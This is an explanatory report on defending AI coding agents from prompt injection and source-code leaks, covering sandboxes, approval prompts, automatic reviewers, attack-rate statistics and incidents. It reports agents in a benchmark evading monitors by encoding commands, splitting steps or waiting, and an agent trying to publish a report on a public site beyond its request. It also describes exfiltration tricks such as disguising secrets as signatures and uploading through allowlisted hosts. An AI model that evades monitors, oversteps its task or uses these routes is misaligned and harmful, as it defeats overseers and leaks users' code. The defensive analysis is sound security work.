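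A network limit restricts only the requests that pass through it. The forum thread *Agent reaches the internet from outside the remote VM* describes a company that connected the Cursor editor to a remote virtual machine with filtered traffic. The agent's terminal commands ran on that machine, and their traffic was filtered. Its web searches, page fetches and MCP calls bypassed the filter because they started from the editor or from Cursor's servers. This is one customer's report, but the reply didn't dispute it and suggested running the agent's tools on the filtered machine. Claude Code's cloud version has a similar exception, because traffic to MCP connectors travels through Anthropic's servers instead of the session's network.

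If the documentation is unclear, an administrator can test the network limit by having the agent try to open a harmless site that is not on the allowlist, first from the shell, then in the browser, and then through each MCP server. If any attempt succeeds, hostile text could make the agent use the same route.

### When trusted software acts on the agent's output

Research published in July 2026 found weaknesses that arise when trusted software outside a sandbox acts on the agent's output. A sandbox restricts the agent's processes, but the developer wants the finished code, so the files they produce are meant to leave the sandbox. If a program outside runs those files or applies settings in them, an attacker who controls their contents gains that program's access.

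Exempting a command from the sandbox can easily give an agent a way out. Docker doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, so Anthropic lets developers exempt chosen Docker commands. But Docker takes instructions from a file in the project, which the agent can edit. An agent hijacked by prompt injection could change that file to give a container access to the developer's home folder, then run the exempted command.

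Claude Code and Cursor both stop sandboxed commands from changing git hooks and the settings folder of VS Code, because other programs would load those files outside the sandbox. Cursor's *sandbox.json reference* lists several more such files. These lists are useful but protect only the files the vendor thought of. They can't include the site's own code or its test scripts, because the agent has to edit those.

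Programs that run the agent's code therefore need their own limits. If the developer downloads the checkout fix and runs its tests on an unprotected laptop, a malicious line planted in the code can read everything the sandbox hid from the agent. The same line could steal deployment keys from the company's automated build system, which often tests a branch as soon as it arrives. The build system should test the agent's branches in a sandbox without those keys, and use the keys only after a person has reviewed the change.

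## Checking each action: approval by the developer or an automatic reviewer

Even a well-contained agent has to take some actions that could leak code. An agent that fixes the checkout bug must push its changes to GitHub, and a network limit that allows GitHub allows pushes to a stranger's repository as well as the company's. Supporters of checking each action argue that an agent may have private code, untrusted content and a way to send data out all at once, as long as the developer or an automatic reviewer checks each action before it runs. An automatic reviewer is a model or classifier that approves or blocks actions in the developer's place.

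### Why tools ask the developer

Whether an action is a leak often depends on what the developer wanted. Uploading a package to a public registry is a leak if the developer asked for a bug fix, but not if they asked the agent to publish the package. A sandbox applies the same limits in both cases. Only the developer knows what they wanted, so the obvious check is to ask them.

Anthropic originally let Claude Code read files freely but made it ask for approval before writing a file, running a shell command or using the network. The company expected this to work because the users were developers, who can read shell commands and already install strangers' packages several times a week.

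Microsoft and Anthropic cited workspace trust when they declined the EMBRACE reports. Developers grant that trust only once, before the agent has done anything. A prompt for each action is more precise, but it shows only the command, so it wouldn't reveal malware like Miasma inside an ordinary test run.

### Approval fatigue

Approval prompts protect users only if users read them. Anthropic noticed within weeks of Claude Code's launch that users were paying less attention to the prompts. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, March 2026) reported that users approve 93% of prompts, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) put the figure at 97%.

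A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most requests are harmless and a careful user would approve nearly all of them too. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual requests. This difference is at best weak evidence of carelessness, because people also reject plans that are safe but bad.

In a more direct test, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

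The testers had no code or keys of their own at stake, so developers on work laptops may do better. But even if developers rejected such commands three times as often, they would still approve more than half of them. The decline during sessions fits fatigue, although testers who approved everything without reading may also have reached 50 prompts sooner.

Frequent prompts also lead people to turn them off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same habits among OpenAI's own staff. A sizable minority had approved every command beginning with "python", which lets the agent run almost any program it can write.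 One person's settings always allowed the agent to start a second Codex with its protections off.

The sandboxing that cut prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use helps here because the remaining prompts concern actions outside the sandbox. Experienced users also cope by approving actions automatically, about twice as often as new users, and interrupting the agent more often when they see it going wrong. Anthropic doubts that this will last, because someone has to watch the agent and people increasingly run several at once.

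### When the request looks authorised

A developer who reads every prompt can still approve a theft that looks like part of the task. In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tested this in a controlled exercise. The researcher sent an employee an email that looked like an ordinary request from a colleague, with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt's setup steps included reading the employee's Amazon cloud credentials, encoding them and sending them to an outside address. The employee ran it. In 25 attempts with the same prompt, Claude sent out the credentials 24 times.

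The 25 attempts all used one prompt and began with one deceived employee, so they don't show how often such a trick would work across a company. Approval fails against this trick because a reviewer, whether a person or a model, compares the agent's action with the user's request. Here the user had asked for the theft, so the action matched. Anthropic concludes that only the environment could have stopped it, with a network limit that blocks the upload and a file limit that keeps the credentials out of reach.

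After the exercise, staff shared the working prompt in Anthropic's Slack, and someone then pointed out that some of the company's internal agents read Slack. The company added a distinctive string to the thread so that it would notice if an agent picked up the text.

Developers can do something similar without a phishing email. If a developer pastes the "steps to reproduce" from a customer's bug report into the chat, the agent receives a stranger's text as the developer's own request.

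### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced an automatic reviewer in March 2026 as a "middle path" between approving every action and skipping the checks. The main agent keeps working while the reviewer judges its actions. Anthropic describes roughly this sequence:

1. The harness applies fixed rules first. If the company has forbidden an action or requires a person to approve it, the reviewer has no say.
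2. Tools that only read or search files go ahead without review, and so do edits inside the project folder.
3. Most other actions, including shell commands, page loads and calls to MCP tools, go to a fast filter that answers yes or no and leans towards blocking.
4. If the filter objects, the reviewing model examines the action again, this time reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.

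The reviewer receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the reviewer toward a bad decision. It also removes tool output, so a hostile web page never reaches the reviewer. Suppose text in a product review on the checkout page leads the agent to upload the .env file. The reviewer sees a request to fix a checkout bug, followed by a command that sends keys to an unknown server. It can block the command without knowing what prompted it.

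This design withholds some useful information from the reviewer. If the agent tries to cancel a job by number, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or guessed it. The reviewer also can't see the contents of a package the agent is about to run.

A separate probe scans tool output before the main agent reads it. If the text looks like a prompt injection, the probe adds a warning but leaves the text in place.

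By default, the reviewer trusts only the project folder and the remote repositories the project already uses, according to Anthropic's documentation. More than 20 rules describe what it should block, such as sending internal data outside, searching for credentials the agent could use, turning off logging, and pushing straight to the main branch. The reviewer makes exceptions for installing packages the project already lists and for pushing to the session's working branch.

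A subagent receives the main agent's instruction as if a user had written it, so a task that no user requested would look fully authorised within the subagent's conversation. The reviewer therefore checks each task before the main agent hands it over, then reviews the subagent's actions when it finishes.

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the developer to approve actions. If there is no developer to ask, it ends the session.

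By August, Anthropic had added a category of actions that the reviewer should never approve, even at the user's request. The category includes sending code or secrets to an outside service, so a developer who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command personally. This is a sensible response to the February exercise, because the employee's apparent consent would no longer count. But the reviewer still has to recognise that an upload sends code or secrets to an outside service, and the August announcement gives no result for the February prompt.

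### How often the reviewer is wrong

The March description of auto mode included error rates for the fast filter alone and for the whole process.

| Test | Error measured | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic staff | Blocked a harmless action | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | Allowed a harmful action | 6.6% | 17% |
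| 1,000 generated attempts to send data out | Allowed a harmful action | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes the reviewer far less annoying, but the reviewer also lets through about three times as many attempts to send data out. A company with valuable source code might prefer a more annoying reviewer that lets fewer of these attempts through.

Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number", though it represents only about nine missed actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no change that helped more than it hurt.

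The 5.7% matters more for leaks, but it may be optimistic because a program generated those attempts, and a real attacker could adjust the attack until it worked. In a later test, the safety company Apollo Research inserted attacks into real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, the reviewer caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed in a set that Anthropic never saw. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

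On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, unless the user or an administrator had already chosen another. It wanted agents to work longer without interruption, and it argued that the reviewer was safer than a typical person clicking through prompts. Anthropic tested the reviewer on the same dangerous commands it had shown the 1,053 testers. The reviewer blocked 89% of them and missed 116, of which the testers had refused only six.

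Evidence from actual use also favors auto mode, but it is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the newest Claude models in auto mode. This is little evidence of how well the automatic reviewer works, because the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time against those models without it.

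Willison (2026), writing about *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted that automatic review is better than constant prompts but noted that it missed 11% of dangerous commands. He asked for more independent confirmation and gave the example of a malicious package whose instructions tell the agent to run a second package, which steals the data, before running the tests. Willison couldn't see how any version of auto mode would catch this, and a reviewer that never sees the package's code would struggle to.

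### Reviewers in Codex, Cursor and Antigravity

OpenAI released a similar feature, Auto-review, for Codex in April 2026. It judges only requests for actions that would normally need approval, such as crossing the sandbox's boundary. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the seven refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

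This arrangement gives the reviewer fewer chances to make a mistake, and the sandbox still confines any harmful command that isn't reviewed. But it works only as well as the sandbox does. If the sandbox allows access to a package registry, the agent can contact that registry without review.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a reviewer that sees relevant tool output as well as the user's messages and the agent's actions. This lets it check where a value came from, which Anthropic's reviewer can't do, but also exposes it to hostile text in the output. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled it into approving some commands. In OpenAI's own tests, the reviewer blocked 99.3% of generated prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data, and 90.3% of overeager actions.

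In Trajectory Labs' test, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time when Codex had full access and 5.83% of the time with Auto-review. Trajectory Labs used its own browser tools, which lacked the safeguards in OpenAI's browser extension, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

For front-end work, Auto-review's most useful trigger is the browser's first visit to a new site. Checking that visit could stop the agent from opening an attacker's URL that contains a key. It would protect less against leaks through a site the reviewer had already approved, if an attacker can publish pages or read logs there.

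An automatic reviewer similarly covers requests outside Cursor's sandbox. Antigravity's recommended settings at launch had no separate reviewer and let the agent decide when to ask for a review. An agent fooled by a hostile page would therefore also decide whether anyone checked its work.

### The August 2026 dispute

Later in August, Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that succeeded in up to 80% of attempts. Anthropic told him that the behaviour was as designed, according to *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026).

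The success rate comes from only 15 runs. According to the blog post *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Rehberger tried three versions of the attack five times each, and they worked three, three and four times. He warned against treating this as a general success rate. The runs show that the attack works, but they don't contradict Trajectory Labs' result, because the attack was not among the 72 scenarios.

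Rehberger and Anthropic disagree about how much protection the automatic reviewer should provide. Rehberger reported that Anthropic considers auto mode a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier. In the company's view, the classifier shouldn't be expected to catch a determined attacker who combines steps that each look harmless, and real protection has to come from operating system and network limits. Rehberger thought this was hard to reconcile with the zero success rate for prompt injections that Anthropic had just advertised.

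Anthropic is right about the technology, and its August announcement said that auto mode "does not eliminate risk". But its staff encouraged people to expect more. Willison quotes Anthropic's Cat Wu telling an audience in July that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". Her colleague Thariq Shihipar wrote that Anthropic should have titled the announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta". A developer who came across either remark could reasonably have thought the automatic reviewer made a sandbox unnecessary.

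In its May 2026 bug-bounty rules, Anthropic took a similar position on a mode in which Claude Code edits project files without asking. If other software then runs those files, Anthropic holds the user who turned the mode on responsible and doesn't count the result as a vulnerability. That argument is weaker for auto mode, because many people have been using it since August without having turned it on.

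The attack also exposed a limit that better detection of hostile text would not remove, because the danger came from the environment in which the agent was working. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, first described the attack as a prompt injection, then accepted a reader's correction that the model had never followed the attacker's instructions. A reviewer that judges one action at a time can also mistake a clean-up for destruction. In a few runs, Claude noticed the attack and tried to stop the harmful program, but auto mode blocked the command.

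Anthropic tightened auto mode in early September. The reviewer no longer automatically approves attempts to fetch credentials from a cloud provider's internal service or to get around network limits, unless the company has marked them as expected. Claude Code also prompts for approval before the agent's first read outside the project folder. Anthropic doesn't claim in the release notes that either change would have stopped Rehberger's attack.

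### Which actions are worth checking

A reviewer can also fail because the agent works around it. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* cites EvasionBench, a September 2026 benchmark of 50 tasks, each requiring an operation that a monitor forbids. The agents knew about the monitor, and no attacker was involved. Given three tries, agents attempted to get around the monitor in up to 98% of cases and succeeded in up to 88%. They encoded commands, split an operation into several steps, or waited until the monitor could no longer see the relevant part of the session. Claude Code and Codex both tell a blocked agent not to look for a way around the decision, but they also encourage it to keep working, which gives it more chances to find one.

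Review can still stop harmful actions. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt. No attacker was trying to fool the reviewer, and the action was plainly outside the request. A network limit might have allowed the upload if developers needed the same site for other work.

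Review is therefore most useful for the outbound actions that a sandbox has to allow. On the checkout task, those are mainly the push and the pull request. Anthropic lets a company require a person's approval for both, and its documentation says these rules apply before the automatic reviewer. The developer would then get two prompts at the end of the task instead of dozens along the way, and would be more likely to read them. Because a push command doesn't show what the agent is pushing, the developer also has to look at the changed files, any screenshots and the description, and check that the destination is the company's own repository.

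## Whether models can resist hostile text often enough

A reviewer has less to catch if the agent ignores hostile text. AI companies train their models to ignore it, and attacks now succeed much less often in their tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of attacks hidden in web pages, files and other outside content, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

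Critics object that an attacker who fails can easily try again, so even a low success rate may be too high. In August 2025, Willison (2025) quoted the security expert Bruce Schneier: "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks." Models have improved a great deal since then, but a lower failure rate still falls short of the security Schneier was asking for.

The disagreement is about how often a determined attacker's text succeeds against a current model and how much of that text an agent will read.

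### How companies train models to resist

OpenAI trains a separate model, GPT-Red, to attack its other models. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, GPT-Red learned through self-play, with rewards for finding attacks. OpenAI then used it to write prompt injections for training GPT-5.6, and took the same approach further with GPT-6 Astra. The model being trained must ignore the injected instructions and still finish the user's task, because if it only had to ignore them, it could get a perfect score by refusing to read anything.

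The 99.79% comes from tests that also use GPT-Red. A model trained against one attacker may have learned that attacker's habits, and could do worse against a person who attacks differently. OpenAI allows for this in its jailbreak tests by taking half of the attacks from an attacker not used in training. It does not mention such a split in its description of the injection tests.

Ye and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can resist hostile text. It may recognise that an instruction comes from a web page and treat it as data, or it may have memorised that requests for .env files are usually attacks. Both lead to the same score on a test of familiar attacks, but only the first protects against a new kind of attack.

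One experiment suggests that much of the resistance to hostile text in OpenAI's 2025 models came from memorisation. Researchers gave agents a shell and a .env file, then asked them to summarise a web page that contained an instruction to upload the file. All but one of the models obeyed in at most 2% of attempts. When the page also contained fake reasoning written in the style of the model's own, attack success rates rose to between 56% and 70%. OpenAI may have since trained this weakness away, but the older models had seemed almost fully resistant until the attack changed.

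### What a success rate measures

Some tests give every model the same fixed list of attacks. This makes comparisons between models fair, but the list gets easier as companies train against similar attacks. OpenAI has dropped two of its older injection tests because recent models get nearly perfect scores on them.

In an adaptive test, the attacker sees what failed and revises the attack, as a real attacker would. Anthropic runs separate adaptive tests of its models for coding, computer use and browser use, and also runs a live bug bounty.

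Fixed and adaptive tests can give very different results. *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 paper by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks tuned to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The paper tested research defences and older models, so the 90% figure doesn't carry over to current coding agents, but it shows that a low attack success rate on a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence of safety.

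The number of attempts matters just as much. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, tested GPT-6 Astra with 1,810 attacks from its early 2026 contests. OpenAI reports an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

If every scenario were equally hard to attack, an 8.5% attack success rate within 15 attempts would mean that about 0.6% of single attempts succeed. But the rate would also be 8.5% if attacks always succeeded in 8.5% of the scenarios and never in the rest. An attacker who found one of those weak scenarios would need only one attempt.

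Results also depend on where the hostile text appears. Fu and colleagues found danger in responses to the agent's own actions, and a test that puts all its attacks in files would miss most of it.

### Results for recent models

Anthropic releases its strongest models in pairs called Fable and Mythos. The two are the same underlying model with different safeguards, mainly for biology and cybersecurity (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*), so results for one are a reasonable guide to the other.

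Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency, reports figures for Fable 5 from Anthropic's June 2026 system card. In a test with 200 attempts per scenario, adaptive attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5, compared with 2.09% against the older Opus 4.8. For browsers, *Prompt Injection Robustness* summarises a comparison between Mythos Preview (an earlier 2026 model) and Opus 4.6.

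| Test | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's indirect attacks, average success | GPT-5.6 Sol: 3.77% | GPT-6 Astra: 0.21% |
| Gray Swan's attacks, at least one success in 15 attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol: 27.0% | GPT-6 Astra: 8.5% |
| Anthropic's adaptive coding attacks, 200 attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8: 2.09% | Fable 5: 0.41% |
| Anthropic's browser attacks, no safeguards | Opus 4.6: 80.41% | Mythos Preview: 0.68% |
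| Anthropic's browser attacks, with safeguards | Opus 4.6: 7.43% | Mythos Preview: 0% |

Each row compares two models on one test. The table cannot show whether OpenAI's or Anthropic's models are safer, because the two companies used different attacks and different ways of counting.

The safeguards around Opus 4.6 made a very large difference in the browser test, but a developer who connects the model to another browser tool may not get them. The safeguards mattered little for the newer model, since only one of 148 attacks succeeded against it without them.

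Later Claude models seem to have improved further. Anthropic reports that prompt injection showed the largest gains of all its agent safety tests from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the system card for those two later models, also found better resistance to injected text. But it described Mythos 5.1 as relatively weak at resisting claims of authorisation that it can't verify. An attacker could try to exploit this with a note saying the developer has already approved an upload.

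Progress has been uneven. Anthropic reported in its system card that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan benchmark. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes researchers who concluded from the same card that the model and its safeguards had become worse at blocking injections, and who accused Anthropic of reporting this quietly beneath a reassuring headline. Both accounts can be true if Mythos 5 did better on Gray Swan's attacks and worse on others. For a company choosing a model, the results for coding and browser use are therefore more useful than the headline.

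In another OpenAI test, an agent is given a browsing task but no internet connection, and unexpectedly finds a message board in the browser's cache. Posts on the board contain instructions to disclose private information or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed such instructions in 52% of runs. GPT-6 Astra never followed them, though it engaged with the board in 27% of runs.

An agent that resists hostile text can still leak data by mistake. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on office tasks with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. Even with the default policy on when to ask the user for confirmation, the model disclosed data improperly in 4.5% of runs. OpenAI designed these tasks to make mistakes likely, so the rate in ordinary work should be lower.

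### How much depends on the wording

Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, measured how much an attacker gains from rewording a request. They gave an agent a secret token and told it to send the token only to one trusted address. They asked the agent to summarise a web page that contained an instruction to send the token elsewhere. An attack counted as a success only if the agent leaked the token after reading the hostile page but not after reading a clean one.

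OpenAI's GPT-4o resisted ten kinds of plainly worded attack in every trial. Rahman and Kim then disguised the request for the token as a routine technical step. GPT-4o sent the token in all 20 trials when the page described it as a signature that had to accompany the summary, and did the same when the page described it as a configuration value. Disguises of this kind worked on five of the six models in the study.

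Five paraphrases of the signature attack succeeded between 0% and 100% of the time, depending on the wording, with an average of 52%. An attacker who tried three of the five would succeed at least once about 96% of the time.

Finding a new pretext that worked was much harder. Rahman and Kim wrote pages around 13 new pretexts, and the attack failed in all 130 trials. When they inserted some of the same pretexts into a page that already worked, success rates reached 60%. A working page is therefore valuable to attackers, who can adapt it with little effort.

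The experiment also supports the idea that models recognise attacks by their vocabulary. Attacks failed when the page called the token a credential. Deleting the agent's rule about keeping the token secret raised the success rate of the disguised attacks only from 31.9% to 38.1%, a difference that could be chance. The model seems to have reacted more to suspicious words on the page than to its own instructions. Even with SecAlign, a published method of training models to ignore injections, 32.5% of the disguised attacks succeeded.

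The study appeared in August 2026, but all six models it tested date from 2024 or earlier, so its percentages are not estimates for GPT-6 Astra or Fable 5.2. The ChatGPT product resisted all 48 valid attempts, and the researchers could not determine why. With 48 attempts, the attack's true success rate could still be as high as about 6%.

### Attacks hidden in a project

Coding agents did poorly in early tests. In 2025, the AIShellJack study tested Cursor and GitHub Copilot with 314 malicious instructions hidden in material such as rules files. The worst-performing combination of tool and model ran the attacker's commands 84% of the time, though the products have changed considerably since then.

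In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied how the developer's own request affects the danger. They planted code in 20 real open-source projects that would send a secret to an outside server. The code was in a configuration or test file, or in a script that such a file started. The attack worked if the agent ran the code, so nothing in the project had to persuade the model.

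Zhu and colleagues ran Codex with GPT-5.4 on these projects 1,920 times. The planted code sent out the secret in 45.5% of runs when the developer asked the agent to run the tests, compared with 24.9% for installing and building the project, 14.8% for adding a feature and 8.6% for fixing a bug. Running the tests was also the most dangerous task in smaller comparisons with GPT-5.5, Claude Code and another agent called OpenCode, and the one in which agents were least likely to warn the developer.

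The bug-fixing figure is less reassuring for the checkout task than it looks. Zhu and colleagues suggest that agents fixing bugs inspect files selectively and are less likely to execute the poisoned ones. But the web shop's developer wants the agent to confirm its fix, which includes running the tests.

The study also varied how the developer phrased the request. Zhu and colleagues collected real prompts from social media, grouped them by style, and rewrote each task in three of the styles: chatty and vague, terse and indirect, and careless and full of typos. Terse requests reduced the odds of a successful attack by 29%. Typos seemed to make attacks slightly more successful and warnings slightly rarer, but both differences could be due to chance.

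This is weak evidence that phrasing matters, and it gives developers little reason to write worse prompts as a security measure. The researchers picked these three styles because they had stood out in a trial on part of the same benchmark, which tends to exaggerate differences. The overall effect of style was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048). They also give two incompatible explanations for the benefit of terse requests. One is that the agent does less work and never reaches the planted code, and the other is that it explores the project more thoroughly and discovers that code.

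Security instructions gave limited protection. Telling the agent not to execute unverified code, for example, made it warn the developer more often but did not clearly reduce the thefts. The warning often came after the code had already run.

### A thousand exposures

Suppose each time an agent is exposed to hostile text, the attack succeeds with the same probability p, independently of other exposures. The chance of at least one success in n exposures is then 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.1%, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 exposures is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

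| Success rate per exposure | 10 exposures | 100 exposures | 1,000 exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

An exposure here means reading text written to hijack an agent, and most web pages contain no such text. If a company's agents open 100,000 pages a year and one page in 10,000 contains an attack, they have ten exposures. If each attack has a 0.1% chance of succeeding, the company has about a 1% chance of a successful attack that year. Nobody has good figures for how common such pages are, so a company can't work out its risk from the attack success rate a vendor reports alone. TechRepublic also notes that OpenAI's percentages are not the probability of a breach in actual use.

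If agents at 1,000 companies each read one malicious package description, and each company has a 0.1% risk of a hijack, the attacker has a 63% chance of hijacking at least one agent. That is enough for an attacker who doesn't care which company they compromise. A company that expects someone to target it should also expect its agents to read far more hostile text than the average company's agents do.

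Exposures are not independent, so the true chance can be lower or higher than the formula gives. If 1,000 agents running the same model read the same text, the attempts largely repeat one another. A wording that fails once will probably keep failing, so the chance of at least one success is lower than 63%. A wording that works is likely to work at many companies at once, so the average number of thefts stays the same but they are more likely to happen together.

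An attacker who learns from failures can succeed more often than the formula predicts. In the Framing Gap study, three independent attempts at 52% each would give an 89% chance of success, but trying three different paraphrases gave 96%. An attacker can also buy access to the same coding agent and test wordings privately. The first page a company's agent reads might then contain an attack that already works most of the time, and the average success rate over a fixed list of attacks would be a poor estimate of its success rate.

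Hostile text can also affect an agent more than once in a session, because it stays in the prompt. A test that ends after one decision, as Rahman and Kim's does, can't detect an instruction that takes effect 20 steps later.

Very low attack success rates are also hard to confirm. Trajectory Labs' 720 failed attempts against Claude's auto mode are compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.4%, even if every attempt is treated as independent. To keep the total risk from 1,000 exposures at 1%, the attack success rate would have to be about one in 100,000. Demonstrating that would take roughly 300,000 independent attempts with no successes, and the result would apply only to attacks like those tested.

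### Attacks outside the laboratory

In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular build tool for JavaScript projects. When a developer installed one, a script searched the machine for keys and tokens and posted them in a public repository under the developer's GitHub account. The attackers later used stolen GitHub tokens to make thousands of private repositories public, exposing companies' source code.

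The malware also used coding agents, but not through prompt injection. It looked for Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and Amazon Q on the machine, started them with their permission checks off, and told them to search for files worth stealing. The agents received this as a request from their user, so training a model to distrust web pages and tool output does not address it. The malware could also steal many of the keys without any model.

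Hostile text played a larger part in the 2026 attack on Cline, an open-source coding agent. Cline's developers used Claude to sort incoming issues on GitHub. In February, the security researcher Adnan Khan showed that an attacker could take over the Claude agent by putting an instruction in an issue's title, and could then reach the credentials for publishing Cline. About a week later, someone published an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool, apparently by this route. It installed another agent, OpenClaw, on users' machines and was downloaded about 4,000 times before Cline withdrew it.

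A single successful attack on one agent was therefore enough to reach thousands of machines. But the unauthorised version installed unwanted software and did not steal source code, and the agent was an automated issue sorter with no browser and no developer watching it.

The third case comes from The Daily Claude (2026), a newsletter that summarises Reddit discussions. It described a user whose agent, Claude Code, was researching video games on The Cutting Room Floor, a well-known wiki. Instead of an article, the site returned instructions to truncate and swap files in the user's repository. Claude Code flagged the text, refused to follow it and carried on with the task. A second user said the same thing had happened to them about a week earlier. The evidence consists of Reddit posts and screenshots. The instructions were meant to damage files, not to steal code.

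None of these three cases involved a web page tricking a coding agent into sending out private source code. Researchers have repeatedly demonstrated this kind of theft, but these cases don't show how often such thefts happen. An attack is also easier to notice when the agent refuses it than when it succeeds. The user learned about the hostile page because Claude Code reported it, but an agent that had sent out source code in a web address might have returned an ordinary answer about video games.

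## Whether outbound paths can be closed while front-end tests still run

An agent fooled by hostile text can't leak source code if it has nowhere to send it. Containment therefore depends on closing the outbound paths, which is awkward in front-end work because a modern page can load fonts, scripts, a card form, a sign-in page and product data from a dozen other companies' servers. Allowing all these connections leaves many outbound paths open, but blocking them may mean the company is no longer testing the page its customers use.

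Domain allowlists are more practical for front-end tests than for research, because a page contacts much the same hosts every time it loads, and a developer can replace most of them with local substitutes. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) calls allowlists impractical for agents that retrieve information from many sources, which is a fair assessment for research.

### What a front-end test contacts

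| What the test contacts | What the company can do | What the test may then miss |
|---|---|---|
| Package registry, download site for the test browser | Install everything beforehand | Nothing, unless the fix needs a new package |
| Web fonts, icons, shared script libraries | Install copies in the project | Later changes on the outside host |
| Delivery prices, address lookup, other outside data | Record the responses and replay them | Requests nobody recorded, changes to the service |
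| Analytics, adverts, chat widget | Use an empty script as a stand-in | Bugs that the real script causes |
| Outside sign-in page | Use a local page that signs in a test user | Faults in the real sign-in |
| Payment service | Use a local program that accepts test cards | Faults in the real card form |
| Final check of the real card form and sign-in | Keep the connection live | Nothing |

For the checkout bug, a stand-in for the payment service is probably enough. If the shop's own code creates two orders when someone clicks twice, it will do so with the stand-in too. But if the provider's script sends the form twice, the bug would not appear in a test with the stand-in. After a person has reviewed the change, the company could run the few tests that need the real service, without the agent.

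A response recorded from the live shop may contain a customer's address or a session token, and any text in it that a stranger wrote will reach the agent on every replay.

Installing packages beforehand also moves some of the risk to the setup stage. In Codex's cloud version, setup scripts have full internet access and the company's secrets, so a malicious package that runs code during installation could steal them before the agent starts. A company can reduce this risk by limiting setup's internet access to the package registry and supplying only the secrets that installation needs.

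The agent also must not be able to act under the looser network policy used for setup once testing begins. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on training AI models, describes sandboxes that switch to a stricter policy before the agent's first command. The software waits for confirmation that the new policy is in force before it continues.

A connection can fail even when the allowlist permits it. In the forum thread *Codex internet access not working*, a developer's tests could not reach Alpaca, an outside service they depended on. Another user pointed out that Node's fetch function had to be configured to use the proxy. Anthropic confirms that fetch ignores the usual proxy settings by default. A developer who doesn't know this may think the allowlist is too strict and allow all internet access, which wouldn't necessarily fix the test.

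### Leaks through permitted hosts

An attacker may have an account on a host that the allowlist includes. OpenAI's preset list for Codex contains github.com, gitlab.com and npmjs.org, where anyone can register and publish. *Permission Denied* (2026), a benchmark that tests coding agents in locked-down environments, uses an allowlist of 205 domains for one of its strict configurations. That list includes gist.github.com, a site for sharing snippets of text and code.

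The attacker can also include an access token for their own account in the hostile text, and the agent then uses it to upload the code to that account. Keeping the company's keys out of the sandbox doesn't prevent this, because the agent doesn't need them.

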